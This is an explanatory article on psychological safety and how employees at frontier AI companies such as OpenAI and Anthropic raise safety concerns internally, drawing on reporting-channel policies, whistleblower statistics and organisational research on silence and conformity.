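# Psychological safety and the internal escalation of concerns in AI companies

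## What it means to raise a concern inside an AI company

Psychological safety is the shared belief in a group that its members can ask questions, admit errors or disagree without punishment or humiliation. In frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models, it affects whether an employee who doubts that a model is safe will tell anyone with the power to act. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, both run formal channels for raising such doubts. But having a formal channel does not prove that employees feel safe using it, and a small team can argue freely about its mistakes without one.

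Voice means raising a problem or doubt with someone who has the power to act on it, and silence means knowingly withholding it. Suppose an engineer thinks her team tested a new model too lightly. Telling her team lead is voice. If the lead dismisses the concern and she writes to a board committee, that is internal escalation, which means taking a concern to a higher or more independent person or body inside the company. Writing to a regulator, a legislator or a journalist would be external whistleblowing, which means disclosing a concern to someone outside the company.

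Retaliation is adverse treatment of someone because they raised a concern. It ranges from exclusion from meetings to dismissal, and the milder forms are hard to distinguish from ordinary management. For example, a lead who stops inviting an engineer to launch reviews after she raises a concern may be punishing her or may only want a shorter meeting. A chilling effect occurs when people keep quiet because they saw, or believe they saw, someone suffer for speaking up. It can take hold even where no retaliation took place.

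### The routes a concern can take

Some companies employ people whose main task is to listen. An ombudsperson is an independent, impartial and confidential adviser who helps people with concerns but does not conduct formal investigations. A speak-up guardian is a named person who hears concerns, supports those who raise them and sees that they get an answer. An integrity line is a telephone or web channel for reports, often on an outside firm's platform, that can accept anonymous ones. With these included, a concern has nine kinds of destination, from the nearest to the most distant:

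| Route | Who learns of the concern | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | One or a few peers | Nobody with authority, though a peer can check the reasoning or join in raising the point |
| Manager | The manager, and anyone the manager tells | The manager, within the team's own work |
| Open forum, such as a staff meeting or message channel | Everyone who attends or reads it, sometimes executives | Any executive who takes it up, though none may have a duty to answer |
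| Confidant, such as an ombudsperson or guardian | As a rule the confidant alone, until the employee agrees to more | Mainly the employee, with advice; a guardian can also press for an answer |
| Integrity line | The staff who handle reports, who may not know the sender's name | Those staff, who can investigate and refer the matter upwards |
| Safety officer or committee | The officer or the members | They can assess the risk and recommend safeguards |
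| Board of directors | The directors, or one of their committees | The board, which can overrule or replace executives |
| Regulator | Agency officials, and later perhaps the company | The agency, where the law gives it power over the matter |
| Public | Everyone, competitors included | Legislators, customers and courts, each indirectly |

Employees don't have to use the channels for raising a concern in any set order, and a channel that reaches more people doesn't necessarily carry more authority. A post in an open forum may reach hundreds of people without obliging any of them to act, while a letter to a board committee reaches a few people who can stop a launch.

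The two companies divide up the middle of this range differently. According to OpenAI's (2026) announcement of its revised Raising Concerns Policy, staff can go to a manager, human resources, the compliance or legal teams, or an anonymous Integrity Line that the company opened in April 2024. The compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible breaches of law or policy, and some issues may go on to the board's Audit Committee. The announcement also affirms that employees may go to government agencies, including the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It does not list the bodies that decide on model safety as recipients of reports, so a technical doubt about a model raised through the Integrity Line may have to be passed on again before it reaches someone who can judge it.

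Anthropic has separate channels for different kinds of concerns. The July 2026 edition of its Transparency Hub lists an emergency alert system for incidents of potentially harmful use, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of its safety commitments. An update Anthropic published in March 2026 widened the reporting channels for violations and let employees make informal inquiries about them. This helps employees who are unsure whether a rule applies, because they can ask before accusing anyone.

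### Who decides whether a model is safe enough

A safety framework is a company's written policy on testing models for severe risks and on the safeguards required. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar. In outline, a framework sets thresholds of dangerous capability, and staff test each model against them. An officer or an advisory group weighs the results, and executives then decide, with oversight from the board.

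Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends the level and type of safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. An employee who persuades the Safety Advisory Group therefore still needs the agreement of executives, who are also responsible for the company's products and revenue.

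OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) describes more of the procedure and sets out how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. Before deploying a model, OpenAI runs a set of evaluations with score levels set in advance. A low score can help rule out a dangerous capability, but a high score does not prove that the model has it, so OpenAI also uses expert testers and outside evaluations. The company bases its final determination on "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It then records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what could invalidate that justification. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that heads the group, while the directors of an Irish subsidiary oversee these risks for EU purposes.

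These arrangements may soon change. In August 2026 OpenAI was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Anthropic created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer to help put its *Responsible Scaling Policy* into effect across the company. The May 2025 version of the policy committed the company to maintaining the post and to a process through which staff could anonymously notify the officer of possible noncompliance. With one named officer, employees know whom to tell about a concern. The arrangement is weaker when the concern is about the officer's own judgement, and the bodies above the officer then matter more.

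The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust sit above the officer at Anthropic. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, elect some of its directors and may in time appoint a majority. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report explaining why it continues to develop and deploy its models, and shares it with the board and the trust. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also let the trust request an outside review of these reports and approve the reviewers, and has required itself to brief the trustees regularly. The trustees therefore have some way to check what executives tell them. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Because the policy keeps changing, an employee who wants to allege a breach must first find out which version was in force at the time.

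### Why a safety doubt differs from a fraud report

The SEC pays whistleblowers whose information leads to successful enforcement. The SEC (2022) told Congress that cases behind its fiscal year 2021 awards involved Ponzi schemes, false statements in marketing materials and accounting violations. Such frauds break a known law and tend to leave records, so an investigator can usually establish whether the report was true.

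A concern about an AI model is often a forecast. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) observed that experts disagree on how likely AI is to cause severe harm, and that the science of evaluating models is immature. AI companies face the same difficulty in their own decisions. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical hacking ability in a forthcoming model, Astra. In cases this close, two competent people can disagree about the same test results without either having done anything wrong.

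Uncertainty also leads people to misjudge concerns in hindsight. Suppose an employee warns, correctly, that a launch has a one-in-twenty chance of causing serious harm. Nineteen times out of twenty, the harm doesn't occur, and she seems to have raised a false alarm. Someone who reports a forged invoice doesn't run that risk, because the invoice is forged regardless of what happens later.

Much of the dispute is also technical. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and found that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late. It also found that some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, which testers use to draw out a model's full ability, such as letting it try a task many times and keeping the best answer. The delay is easy to confirm, but judging whether the missing techniques hid a dangerous capability takes specialist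 knowledge. Anthropic's specialists believed that the risk of a large underestimate was low. An employee who disagreed would have needed to raise the concern with someone who could follow the technical argument, and a general compliance team may not include such a person.

Many things that worry safety staff, such as a rushed test or a thin safety margin, may not break any statute. Anthropic keeps two documents for this reason. Its Frontier Compliance Framework serves California's frontier AI law (SB 53) and other rules, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and can go further than the law. OpenAI has a similar pair. Its legal document covers risks that include a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, and its Preparedness Framework allows for practices that exceed current legal requirements.

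The same worry can be an allegation that the company broke the law, a noncompliance report (a report that the company has broken its own safety framework), or a disagreement with a decision that broke no rule. The distinction between the last two depends on the framework's wording. According to GovAI, Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability, so continuing without them would have broken a written commitment. In version 3.1 (April 2026), Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause even where the policy does not require it. An employee who thinks the company should pause in such a case disagrees with a decision but has no breach to report. Which of these concerns the law protects depends on the jurisdiction and on who receives them.

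### How many people try the inside first

Internal routes matter partly because most insiders who report a problem externally seem to have tried them first, or at least believed that the company already knew. The usual evidence in debates about AI whistleblowing is that three-quarters of SEC whistleblower award recipients had first tried to deal with the problem inside their organisation. This figure comes from the SEC's report for fiscal year 2021, which makes a narrower claim.

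The SEC wrote that about 60% of that year's award recipients were current or former insiders of the organisation they reported. More than 75% of those insiders had raised their concerns with supervisors, compliance staff or an internal reporting channel, or had understood that a supervisor or the relevant compliance staff already knew of the violations. That works out to at least about 45% of all recipients. The figure includes people who told nobody inside because they believed the company already knew, and the SEC did not say how many there were.

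The percentages are based on small numbers. In *Going Dark(er)*, Platt (2023), a law professor at the University of Kansas, quotes the SEC's running totals of award recipients, which were 106 in the 2020 report and 214 in the 2021 report. Of the roughly 108 recipients added that year, about 65 were insiders and about 50 had spoken up or thought the company knew. Two years earlier, the SEC recorded that seven of its eight award recipients had reported their concerns to the company, which is a higher share.

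Newer figures are hard to find. Every SEC annual report from fiscal year 2014 on had given the share of insiders who first reported internally, but Platt found that the SEC dropped this figure without explanation in 2022. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) also omits it.

Award recipients are also an unusual group. In fiscal year 2025 the SEC received about 27,000 tips, some 12,000 of them from two people, and made awards to 48 individuals. An award requires a successful case with sanctions above $1 million. Nobody has to report internally first, but doing so can raise the payment, so the programme gives people a reason to try the company. The figures also leave out employees whose company fixed the problem when they mentioned it, and those who saw something and told no one. They support the claim that insiders who succeed outside had usually either told the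 company or thought it already knew, but they cannot show how many of the people who notice a problem speak up at all.

Raising concerns internally also matters to staff at AI companies for a reason the SEC data cannot capture. If a concern is about lawful conduct, a regulator may have no power to intervene, and the executives and directors who made the decision may be the only people who can change it. The companies also depend on staff raising concerns internally. OpenAI lists employee escalation among the ways it detects possible safety incidents, alongside automated monitoring, user complaints, and notice from regulators or the press.

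## How employees decide whether to speak or stay silent

Before a safety concern reaches anyone with authority, an employee has to notice the problem, decide that it is real, expect someone to listen, weigh the personal risk of speaking up and choose whom to approach. She can drop the matter at any of these points, sometimes without feeling that she has made a decision. Most research on these judgements comes from hospitals, factories and offices rather than AI companies.

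Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees from industries such as consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals. Thirty-four (85%) recalled at least one time when they had felt unable to raise with a boss an issue they thought important. About a third had kept quiet about problems in how the organisation worked or performed, and 22.5% about disagreements with company policies or decisions. A man at a not-for-profit said that staff generally didn't tell project directors about holes in the research process.

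The researchers recruited their interviewees from part-time MBA classes and told them in advance that the study was about speaking up, so the 85% figure is a poor guide to how common silence is elsewhere. The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave.

### Noticing a problem and believing it

*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) opens with a nurse who found a bag of lidocaine hanging by a heart surgery patient's bed where there should have been heparin, which prevents blood clots. At least six health professionals had been responsible for the patient between the prescription and the discovery. Edmondson, a management researcher at Harvard, considers the failure to notice an error as critical as the error itself.

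An employee who notices something odd may doubt her own reading of it. Of the employees Milliken and colleagues interviewed, 32.5% gave their lack of experience, tenure or rank as a reason for silence. Employees may also stay silent because they believe they need solid data or a ready solution before speaking. This is one of five beliefs that Detert and Edmondson (2011) identified in *Implicit Voice Theories*, which reports four studies of what people take for granted about when speaking up at work is risky or inappropriate.

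The rule that employees need solid evidence before speaking up keeps out careless complaints but also early warnings, because the evidence for a problem is usually thinnest when the problem is new. The rule suits concerns about a forged invoice better than doubts about a model. An engineer who suspects that a test has underestimated a model's abilities may be unable to prove it without running more tests, and she may need permission to run them.

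### Why some teams hear about more errors

Edmondson designed her hospital study to test whether better-led units made fewer drug errors. She selected eight units at random from two urban teaching hospitals. Over six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reviewing charts, visiting the units daily and collecting confidential reports. Edmondson separately surveyed the nurses, doctors and pharmacists, and 159 of the 289 replied. The rate of detected errors ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient-days across the units.

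Contrary to her expectation, units whose staff rated the nurse manager's coaching more highly had more detected errors, with a correlation of .74 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Either good managers led people to make more mistakes, or their staff were more willing to reveal them.

The details favour the second explanation. The correlation with coaching was .79 for errors that came to light only through voluntary reports. It was .31, and not statistically significant, for errors that investigators also found in the charts, where staff were less able to hide them. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey answers, ranked the eight units by how openly people discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, with one clear exception. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager had made her feel "on trial".

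Edmondson's sample of eight units was very small, and she acknowledged that she could not separate the errors people made from the errors someone detected. The data therefore cannot show whether open units also make fewer mistakes, but they do show why a low count of reported problems is hard to interpret. If one team at an AI company files ten safety concerns a year and another files none, the company cannot tell from those numbers which team has safer practices.

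The differences also appeared between units of the same hospital. In *Secret Errors Kill*, Edmondson told Harvard Magazine that the differences were between small work groups, typically of four to 20 people, and had a lot to do with particular doctors and nurse managers. If the same is true of AI companies, an employee's experience of speaking up may depend more on her team than on her employer.

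### Measuring psychological safety

*Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) introduced the usual definition of team psychological safety and a way to measure it. Edmondson distinguished it from cohesion, because members of a close-knit group can be reluctant to disagree with one another. She also distinguished it from permissiveness and constant cheerfulness.

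Edmondson's scale consists of seven statements that team members rate by how far they agree:

- "It is safe to take a risk on this team."
- "Members of this team are able to bring up problems and tough issues."
- "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you."
- No one on the team would deliberately undermine the respondent's efforts.
- People on the team sometimes reject others for being different.
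- It is difficult to ask other members for help.
- The team values and uses the respondent's skills.

Agreeing with the statements about mistakes, rejection and difficulty getting help lowers the score. Edmondson tested the scale at an office furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees, where 427 members of 51 teams completed her survey. Answers to the seven statements were highly consistent (a reliability of .82, where 1 is the maximum), and teammates' answers were similar enough for her to treat the score as a property of the team.

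Teams that scored higher on psychological safety reported more learning behaviour, which includes asking for help, discussing errors and seeking feedback. Edmondson found that psychological safety accounted for 63% of the variation between teams in learning behaviour when members rated it themselves, and 35% when managers outside the team rated it. The 35% figure is more trustworthy, because people who feel good about their team may rate everything about it highly.

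Edmondson had also expected teams to learn more when they were confident in their own ability, but this confidence added little once she accounted for psychological safety. How members expected their colleagues to respond mattered more. One publications team scored 3.9, while two teams with the same design and resources scored 5.0 and 5.9. A member of the lowest-scoring team said that the leader did not want to know when things went badly.

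### Fear and futility

Employees can stay silent because they expect to suffer for speaking or because they expect nothing to change. Milliken and colleagues heard both reasons, and most of their interviewees gave more than one:

| What employees expected if they spoke | Share of the 40 who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| A bad label, such as troublemaker or complainer | 30% |
| Damage to relationships they relied on | 27.5% |
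| No effect, so that speaking would be pointless | 25% |
| Retaliation, such as losing a job or a promotion | 22.5% |
| Harm or embarrassment to someone else | 20% |

The counts for futility and retaliation differ by one person in a sample of 40, so their order means little. But formal punishment was clearly only one of several fears. Milliken and colleagues proposed a tentative theory of how a label alone could harm an employee. Once coworkers hear that she is a troublemaker, they interpret her next question as an attempt to cause trouble. They leave her out of discussions, she loses information and cooperation, and her work suffers, which seems to confirm the label. No manager has to decide to punish her, so a ban on retaliation may never apply.

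Employees also pick up these expectations from each other. Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken proposed in 2000 that people form shared beliefs about the danger or futility of speaking by swapping information and interpreting events together. They called the result organisational silence. The later interviews fit this model. Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 believed that colleagues knew of the same issue and also felt uncomfortable raising it. One woman in financial services stayed silent because she knew a colleague had already complained to the boss and got a dismissive reply.

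Managers may also doubt that speaking up is welcome. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* cites an Industry Week survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly.

Feeling powerless also contributes to silence. Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan studied this link in a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey across many industries. According to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* (2014), they found that people who felt they had little power relative to others at work were more likely to withhold concerns, but that this effect was much weaker among those who saw their supervisor as open to input.

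### A worked example

Fear and futility can produce the same silence, but they call for different remedies. An example with invented numbers makes the difference clear. Suppose an engineer has a doubt about a model that is 20% likely to be right. If it is right, speaking has a 10% chance of changing the decision and so averting the harm, which would be worth 100 units to her. Speaking also carries a 30% chance of a loss of 10 units, which might include a missed promotion, a strained friendship or forfeited company shares. In this simple model she speaks only if

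*chance the doubt is right × chance of changing the decision × value of averting the harm*

is greater than

*chance of a loss × size of the loss*.

| Situation | Expected gain | Expected cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 × 0.1 × 100 = 2 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | She stays silent |
| Her chance of being heard doubles | 0.2 × 0.2 × 100 = 4 | 3 | She speaks |
| Her risk of a loss falls to 10% | 2 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | She speaks |
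| She faces no risk but has no chance of being heard | 0 | 0 | She has no reason to speak |

Either remedy works from this starting point. Protection cannot help the employee in the last row, because she expects no one to act on what she says. If the company guarantees her safety but never changes a launch plan in response to a concern, she still gains nothing by speaking. Better evidence would help her in the same way as a better hearing, since a doubt that is 40% likely to be right also has an expected gain of 4.

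The engineer in the example stays silent because she counts only what averting the harm is worth to her, not because she is timid or careless. If averting it were worth 10,000 units to everyone it would affect, speaking up would bring them an expected benefit of 200 units, at a loss to her of 3. Staying silent can therefore be sensible for an employee even when it is very bad for everyone else.

Milliken and colleagues thought their interviewees reasoned in roughly this way, but warned that such a calculation leaves out emotion. Frightened people more readily recall information that fits their fear, so they may overestimate the danger. If the engineer's real risk is 10% but feels like 30%, she stays silent because she has misjudged her own company. Credible information about what happened to earlier objectors could correct her estimate, provided they were treated well.

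Some employees stay silent without weighing the likely consequences of speaking up. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson as saying that silence sometimes comes from "a sense of inappropriateness" rather than intense fear. An employee who feels that it isn't her place to question a launch may not speak up even if the likely consequences improve.

### Choosing whom to tell

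The unspoken rules also affect which route an employee takes. Besides the demand for solid data, the list in From the pages' *Implicit voice theories* (2012), a blog's notes on Detert and Edmondson's paper, has four beliefs:

- The boss identifies with the current way of doing things, and so will take criticism of it personally.
- An employee should not go over the boss's head.
- An employee should not embarrass the boss in front of others.
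- Speaking up damages careers.

Together these beliefs leave an employee few ways to raise a concern. If she expects her manager to take offence, she will avoid him. If she also thinks it wrong to bypass him, she will not write to a safety committee or the board, or post in an open forum, which might embarrass him. She may be left with only a colleague, a confidant or an anonymous line. Publishing a list of channels does little to help her, since she already knows they exist and believes a decent employee would not use them.

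### How strong the evidence is

Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues (2017) combined 136 samples, covering more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups, in *Psychological Safety*. In studies of individuals, psychological safety correlated .62 with learning behaviour and .52 with information sharing, but only .31 with voice, or speaking up. The voice figure comes from eight samples and 4,758 people, and squaring it shows that safety and voice share about 10% of their variation. People who feel safe speak up more, but most of the variation in speaking up must have other sources, and a belief that it would be futile is a plausible one.

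Critics have reason to question how psychological safety is measured. Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Analysis and Systematic Review of the Measures of Psychological Safety*, reviewed 217 studies, all of which relied on self-reports rather than observed behaviour. Asking people about psychological safety is reasonable because it is a belief, but this justification is weaker when the same person also reports how often she speaks up. Edmondson avoided part of this problem by using outside managers' ratings in the factory and independent investigators in the hospitals.

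The link between psychological safety and performance is also less solid than popular accounts suggest. For individuals, Frazier and colleagues found a correlation of .40 with subjective ratings of performance, but only .07 with objective measures such as financial results. The correlation was .54 in published studies and .19 in unpublished ones, which suggests that journals favoured strong results. At group level, however, neither difference was statistically significant, and the overall correlation was .29.

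Edmondson argued that feeling safe improves performance indirectly, by letting people learn. She accepted that time spent on learning could reduce efficiency in highly routine tasks. Testing a new AI model for unknown dangers is far from routine, so her argument applies to it better than to many of the jobs in these studies.

Another criticism is that psychological safety may be the same thing as trust. Edmondson's own data could not conclusively separate the two. Frazier and colleagues found some support for a distinction. Psychological safety explained a further 22% of the variation in task performance after they accounted for trust in the leader, while trust explained only a further 1% after they accounted for psychological safety. That calculation depends on the same performance figures, so it has the same weaknesses.

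It remains hard to tell whether employees speak up because they feel safe or feel safe because their earlier concerns were received well. Edmondson surveyed one company at one time, and she recognised that her model left out a feedback loop in which people who take a risk and escape punishment come to feel safer. The evidence supports the idea that fear of colleagues' reactions keeps information from surfacing, but it is too weak to predict how many more concerns a company would hear if its psychological safety score rose by a given amount.

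### What is different for AI researchers

Some AI researchers have less to fear than most employees. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist argued in early 2025 that technical staff have unusual power over their employers because talent is scarce. He reported that standout researchers received packages of $5 million or more a year, and that losing staff could be fatal to a lab. Someone who could find an equally good job within a week might value the possible loss in the worked example at 2 units instead of 10. Her expected loss would then fall to 0.6, and she would speak.

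The same job offers also make it easy to leave without speaking up, and they don't give employees any more reason to think that speaking up would change anything. The Brookings commentary concedes that perhaps no employee can stop a release alone, and that some people resigned after finding they could not affect their company's direction. Doubt that anyone will act may deter the most sought-after researchers more than fear of dismissal does.

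An employee whose work visa depends on her employer may have to find a new sponsor quickly or leave the country if she loses her job. If that raises her possible loss to 50 units, neither remedy is enough. Cutting the risk to 10% still leaves her an expected loss of 5, and doubling her chance of being heard raises the expected gain to only 4. Two colleagues with the same doubt about the same model could therefore make opposite decisions because one has more to lose by speaking up.

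Prestige may also silence junior staff. The Institute for Classical Dialogue, which describes itself as an independent organisation, points out that a junior AI safety researcher may sit across from someone whose papers she studied at university. She then risks looking naive if she asks a basic question. The institute also argues that telling staff the door is open does little to overcome the effect of prestige. Morrison, See and Pan's results are more hopeful, but they concern supervisors whom employees saw as open, and employees may not believe a manager who says the door is open.

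Direct evidence from AI companies is scarce. The Institute for Classical Dialogue invited interns and researchers with less than five years' experience to take a four-minute survey on silence, but the invitation included no results. The survey was aimed at organisations such as METR and Redwood, which study or evaluate models but do not build frontier ones. Google does build frontier models, and its study of 180 of its own teams brought psychological safety into the mainstream, according to the State of Michigan's *Questions about Psychological Safety Answered*. However, that study examined what makes teams perform well, and it predates today's frontier models.

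It is unclear whether any frontier developer has published a survey of how safe its staff feel raising doubts about its models. A survey that used only the seven statements in Edmondson's scale would not cover whether speaking up ever changes a decision. A team could score highly on the scale even if its members no longer expected the executives who approve a launch to listen to them.

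## Pressure to conform in companies with a mission

An employee may trust her colleagues, expect a fair hearing and still hold back a doubt because she thinks raising it would damage a cause she shares with them. OpenAI and Anthropic both recruit people to the cause of making sure very powerful AI turns out well for humanity. When an employee says a model is too risky to launch, her colleagues may conclude that she no longer believes in the cause.

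### How disagreement comes to look like disloyalty

The organisational psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in 1987 that organisations become more uniform because people apply to employers whose values they share, employers choose applicants who seem to fit, and people who fit badly leave. AI companies have sorted some of their staff by views on safety in this way. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI in 2021 to start a company that has long pitched itself as the more responsible one. Jacob Coxon, a researcher whose resignation from Anthropic drew worldwide attention in September 2026, had also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier that year. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report in Greek, attributes his move to Anthropic's reputation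 for safety. Such moves bring worried people from one company into another where most colleagues already agree about the danger and the company's response to it.

Friendships can add to the pressure to conform. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that three of the six members of Coxon's teenage mathematics team went on to work for AI labs. Logan Graham, who now leads Anthropic's work on stress-testing models, went to parties at Coxon's former residence in London. In such a small circle, an employee who falls out with colleagues may also lose friends, though nobody seems to have measured how much this affects AI staff.

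Staff who regard a rival as worse have another reason to stay united. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said Anthropic sometimes seemed to have an "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead.

The fear of rivals supports an argument that is common in the industry:

1. Someone will soon build very powerful AI, whatever any one company does.
2. The outcome depends partly on how careful the builder is.
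3. This company is more careful than its rivals.
4. If this company slows down, the outcome therefore gets worse.

Anthropic has long held a version of this view. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described the company's belief that leading on safety requires building advanced models. In June 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark made a similar argument to Congress about countries. IT Brew's *Anthropic co-founder makes case for proliferation of AI systems* (2025) reports that he said AI built in democracies would lead to better technology for everyone, but insisted that the United States had to get safety right.

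The argument is hard to rebut from inside a company. An engineer who says that a model is dangerous doesn't contradict any of the four steps, because the danger of the technology is already a premise of the argument. To rebut it, she would have to show that rivals are more careful or further behind than her colleagues think, and she cannot see the rivals' work. Staff at every company can believe the third step, even though it cannot be true of all the companies.

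### What experiments show about conformity

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch studied group pressure by asking people to say which of three lines matched a fourth, a task with an obvious answer. The others in the room, usually seven to nine people, were working for Asch and gave the same wrong answer aloud on 12 of the 18 rounds. The 123 participants, all male college students, went along with the wrong answer on 36.8% of those rounds, while people who answered alone made errors less than 1% of the time. About three-quarters of the students conformed at least once.

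Participants conformed only about a quarter as often when they had one ally who gave the right answer. Even an ally whose answer was further from the truth than the majority's helped, so the main benefit came from breaking the unanimity. Errors rose sharply again when the ally began agreeing with the majority partway through.

Later results vary with who takes part. Rod Bond and Peter Smith combined 133 studies from 17 countries in 1996 and found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. In 1980, Stephen Perrin and Christopher Spencer recorded only one conforming answer in 396 trials with British students of engineering, mathematics and chemistry. They found much more conformity when the participants were young men on probation and the majority were probation officers, who had power over them. Many AI researchers have training similar to the students', so they might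 resist pressure from peers well, but perhaps less well from people with power over them. Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated the experiment in Switzerland with 210 participants, who conformed 33% of the time, and published the results in 2023. Paying for correct answers cut this to 25%, and on political opinions the rate was 38%.

These participants were among strangers and had little at stake. The line task also had an obvious right answer, whereas a doubt about a model may rest on ambiguous tests. In 1955, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished between conforming to be accepted and conforming because other people may know better. An engineer who defers to ten specialists may be reasoning well. But the specialists may also be deferring to each other, in which case their ten matching opinions are much weaker evidence than they seem.

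### The weak case for groupthink

Irving Janis's theory of groupthink, published in 1972, seems to describe a company with a mission almost exactly. He studied policy disasters such as the 1961 US invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs, and argued that members of close-knit groups can value agreement above assessing the alternatives realistically. His list of symptoms included belief in the group's own morality, stereotyped views of opponents, self-censorship and pressure on doubters.

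The evidence for Janis's theory of groupthink is much weaker than its fame suggests. Janis chose cases that he already knew had ended badly, so he could not tell whether successful groups behaved the same way. In 1992, Philip Tetlock and colleagues coded historical accounts of group decisions and found that faults in how the group was organised predicted the symptoms of groupthink, but close ties between members did not. Marlene Turner and Anthony Pratkanis found little research support for the full theory in a 1998 review. In the same year, Roderick Kramer used newer records to argue that President Kennedy's political calculations explained the Bay of Pigs decision better. A strong shared purpose at an AI company is therefore poor evidence that its decisions are bad. It is more useful to examine how the company reaches those decisions, including whether leaders state their own view before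 hearing others.

Companies sometimes try to prevent premature agreement by appointing a devil's advocate, who argues against a plan whatever she believes. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared this with genuine dissent in experiments published in 2001. People who faced a genuine dissenter thought more widely and produced more original ideas, whereas those who faced a devil's advocate tended to find further arguments for what they already believed. But in a 1990 meta-analysis, Charles Schwenk found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than relying on an unchallenged expert. Appointing a critic is therefore probably better than having none, but it is a poor substitute for hearing from an employee who actually disagrees.

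### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave (exit) or try to change it (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave and so gives them more reason to speak. The threat of leaving makes their complaints more effective, but when leaving is very easy, people may never learn to argue.

Hirschman also saw a trap for loyal members of organisations that can harm everyone. A customer who stops buying a bad product escapes it, but a researcher who leaves an AI company remains exposed to whatever the company builds. She may stay to prevent something worse, and the more dangerous the company seems, the stronger her reason to stay. Hirschman pointed to officials who had doubts about the Vietnam War but stayed in government. Their colleagues tolerated them as resident doubters, whose objections everyone could predict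 and discount.

Dominic Packer's research gives a more hopeful account of loyalty. In 2008 he proposed that members who identify strongly with a group will challenge its norms when they think the norms harm it. He and Alison Chasteen tested this and reported in 2010 that strongly identified members became more willing to dissent when they considered harm to the group as a whole, but not to individuals. Weakly identified members did not show this pattern. The studies measured what people, mostly students, were willing to say, and nobody's job was at risk. If the result carries over to companies, a committed employee is most likely to object when she sees a decision as a betrayal of the mission. It also matters whether she identifies with the mission or with the company, a question that arose at OpenAI in November 2023.

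### The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

Ilya Sutskever was both OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its directors. In May 2026 he testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI that he had considered acting to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, at least a year before the board voted to remove him. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he had discussed it "for a long time" with Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and had spent about a year gathering evidence of what he called Altman's "consistent pattern of lying".

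Sutskever gave more detail in a deposition in October 2025. At the request of independent directors, he wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of undermining executives and pitting them against each other. He also wrote a critical memo about the company's president, Greg Brockman. He sent the Altman memo only to the three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, in a disappearing email because he feared a leak. Although he was a founder with a board seat, he kept the memo from Altman because he expected Altman to make the discussions "disappear".

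The memo also shows how secrecy can weaken a complaint. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. In one section, Sutskever accused Altman of misreporting a colleague's view on whether the model GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review. Sutskever had not asked that colleague, and he conceded in the deposition that he did not know whether the review had taken place. He said he had since learned how important firsthand knowledge is. Checking the claims would have meant telling more people, which would have raised the chance that Altman found out.

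The directors also had concerns. Toner testified that no single event led to Altman's dismissal, and described a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to board oversight (Fortune, 2026).

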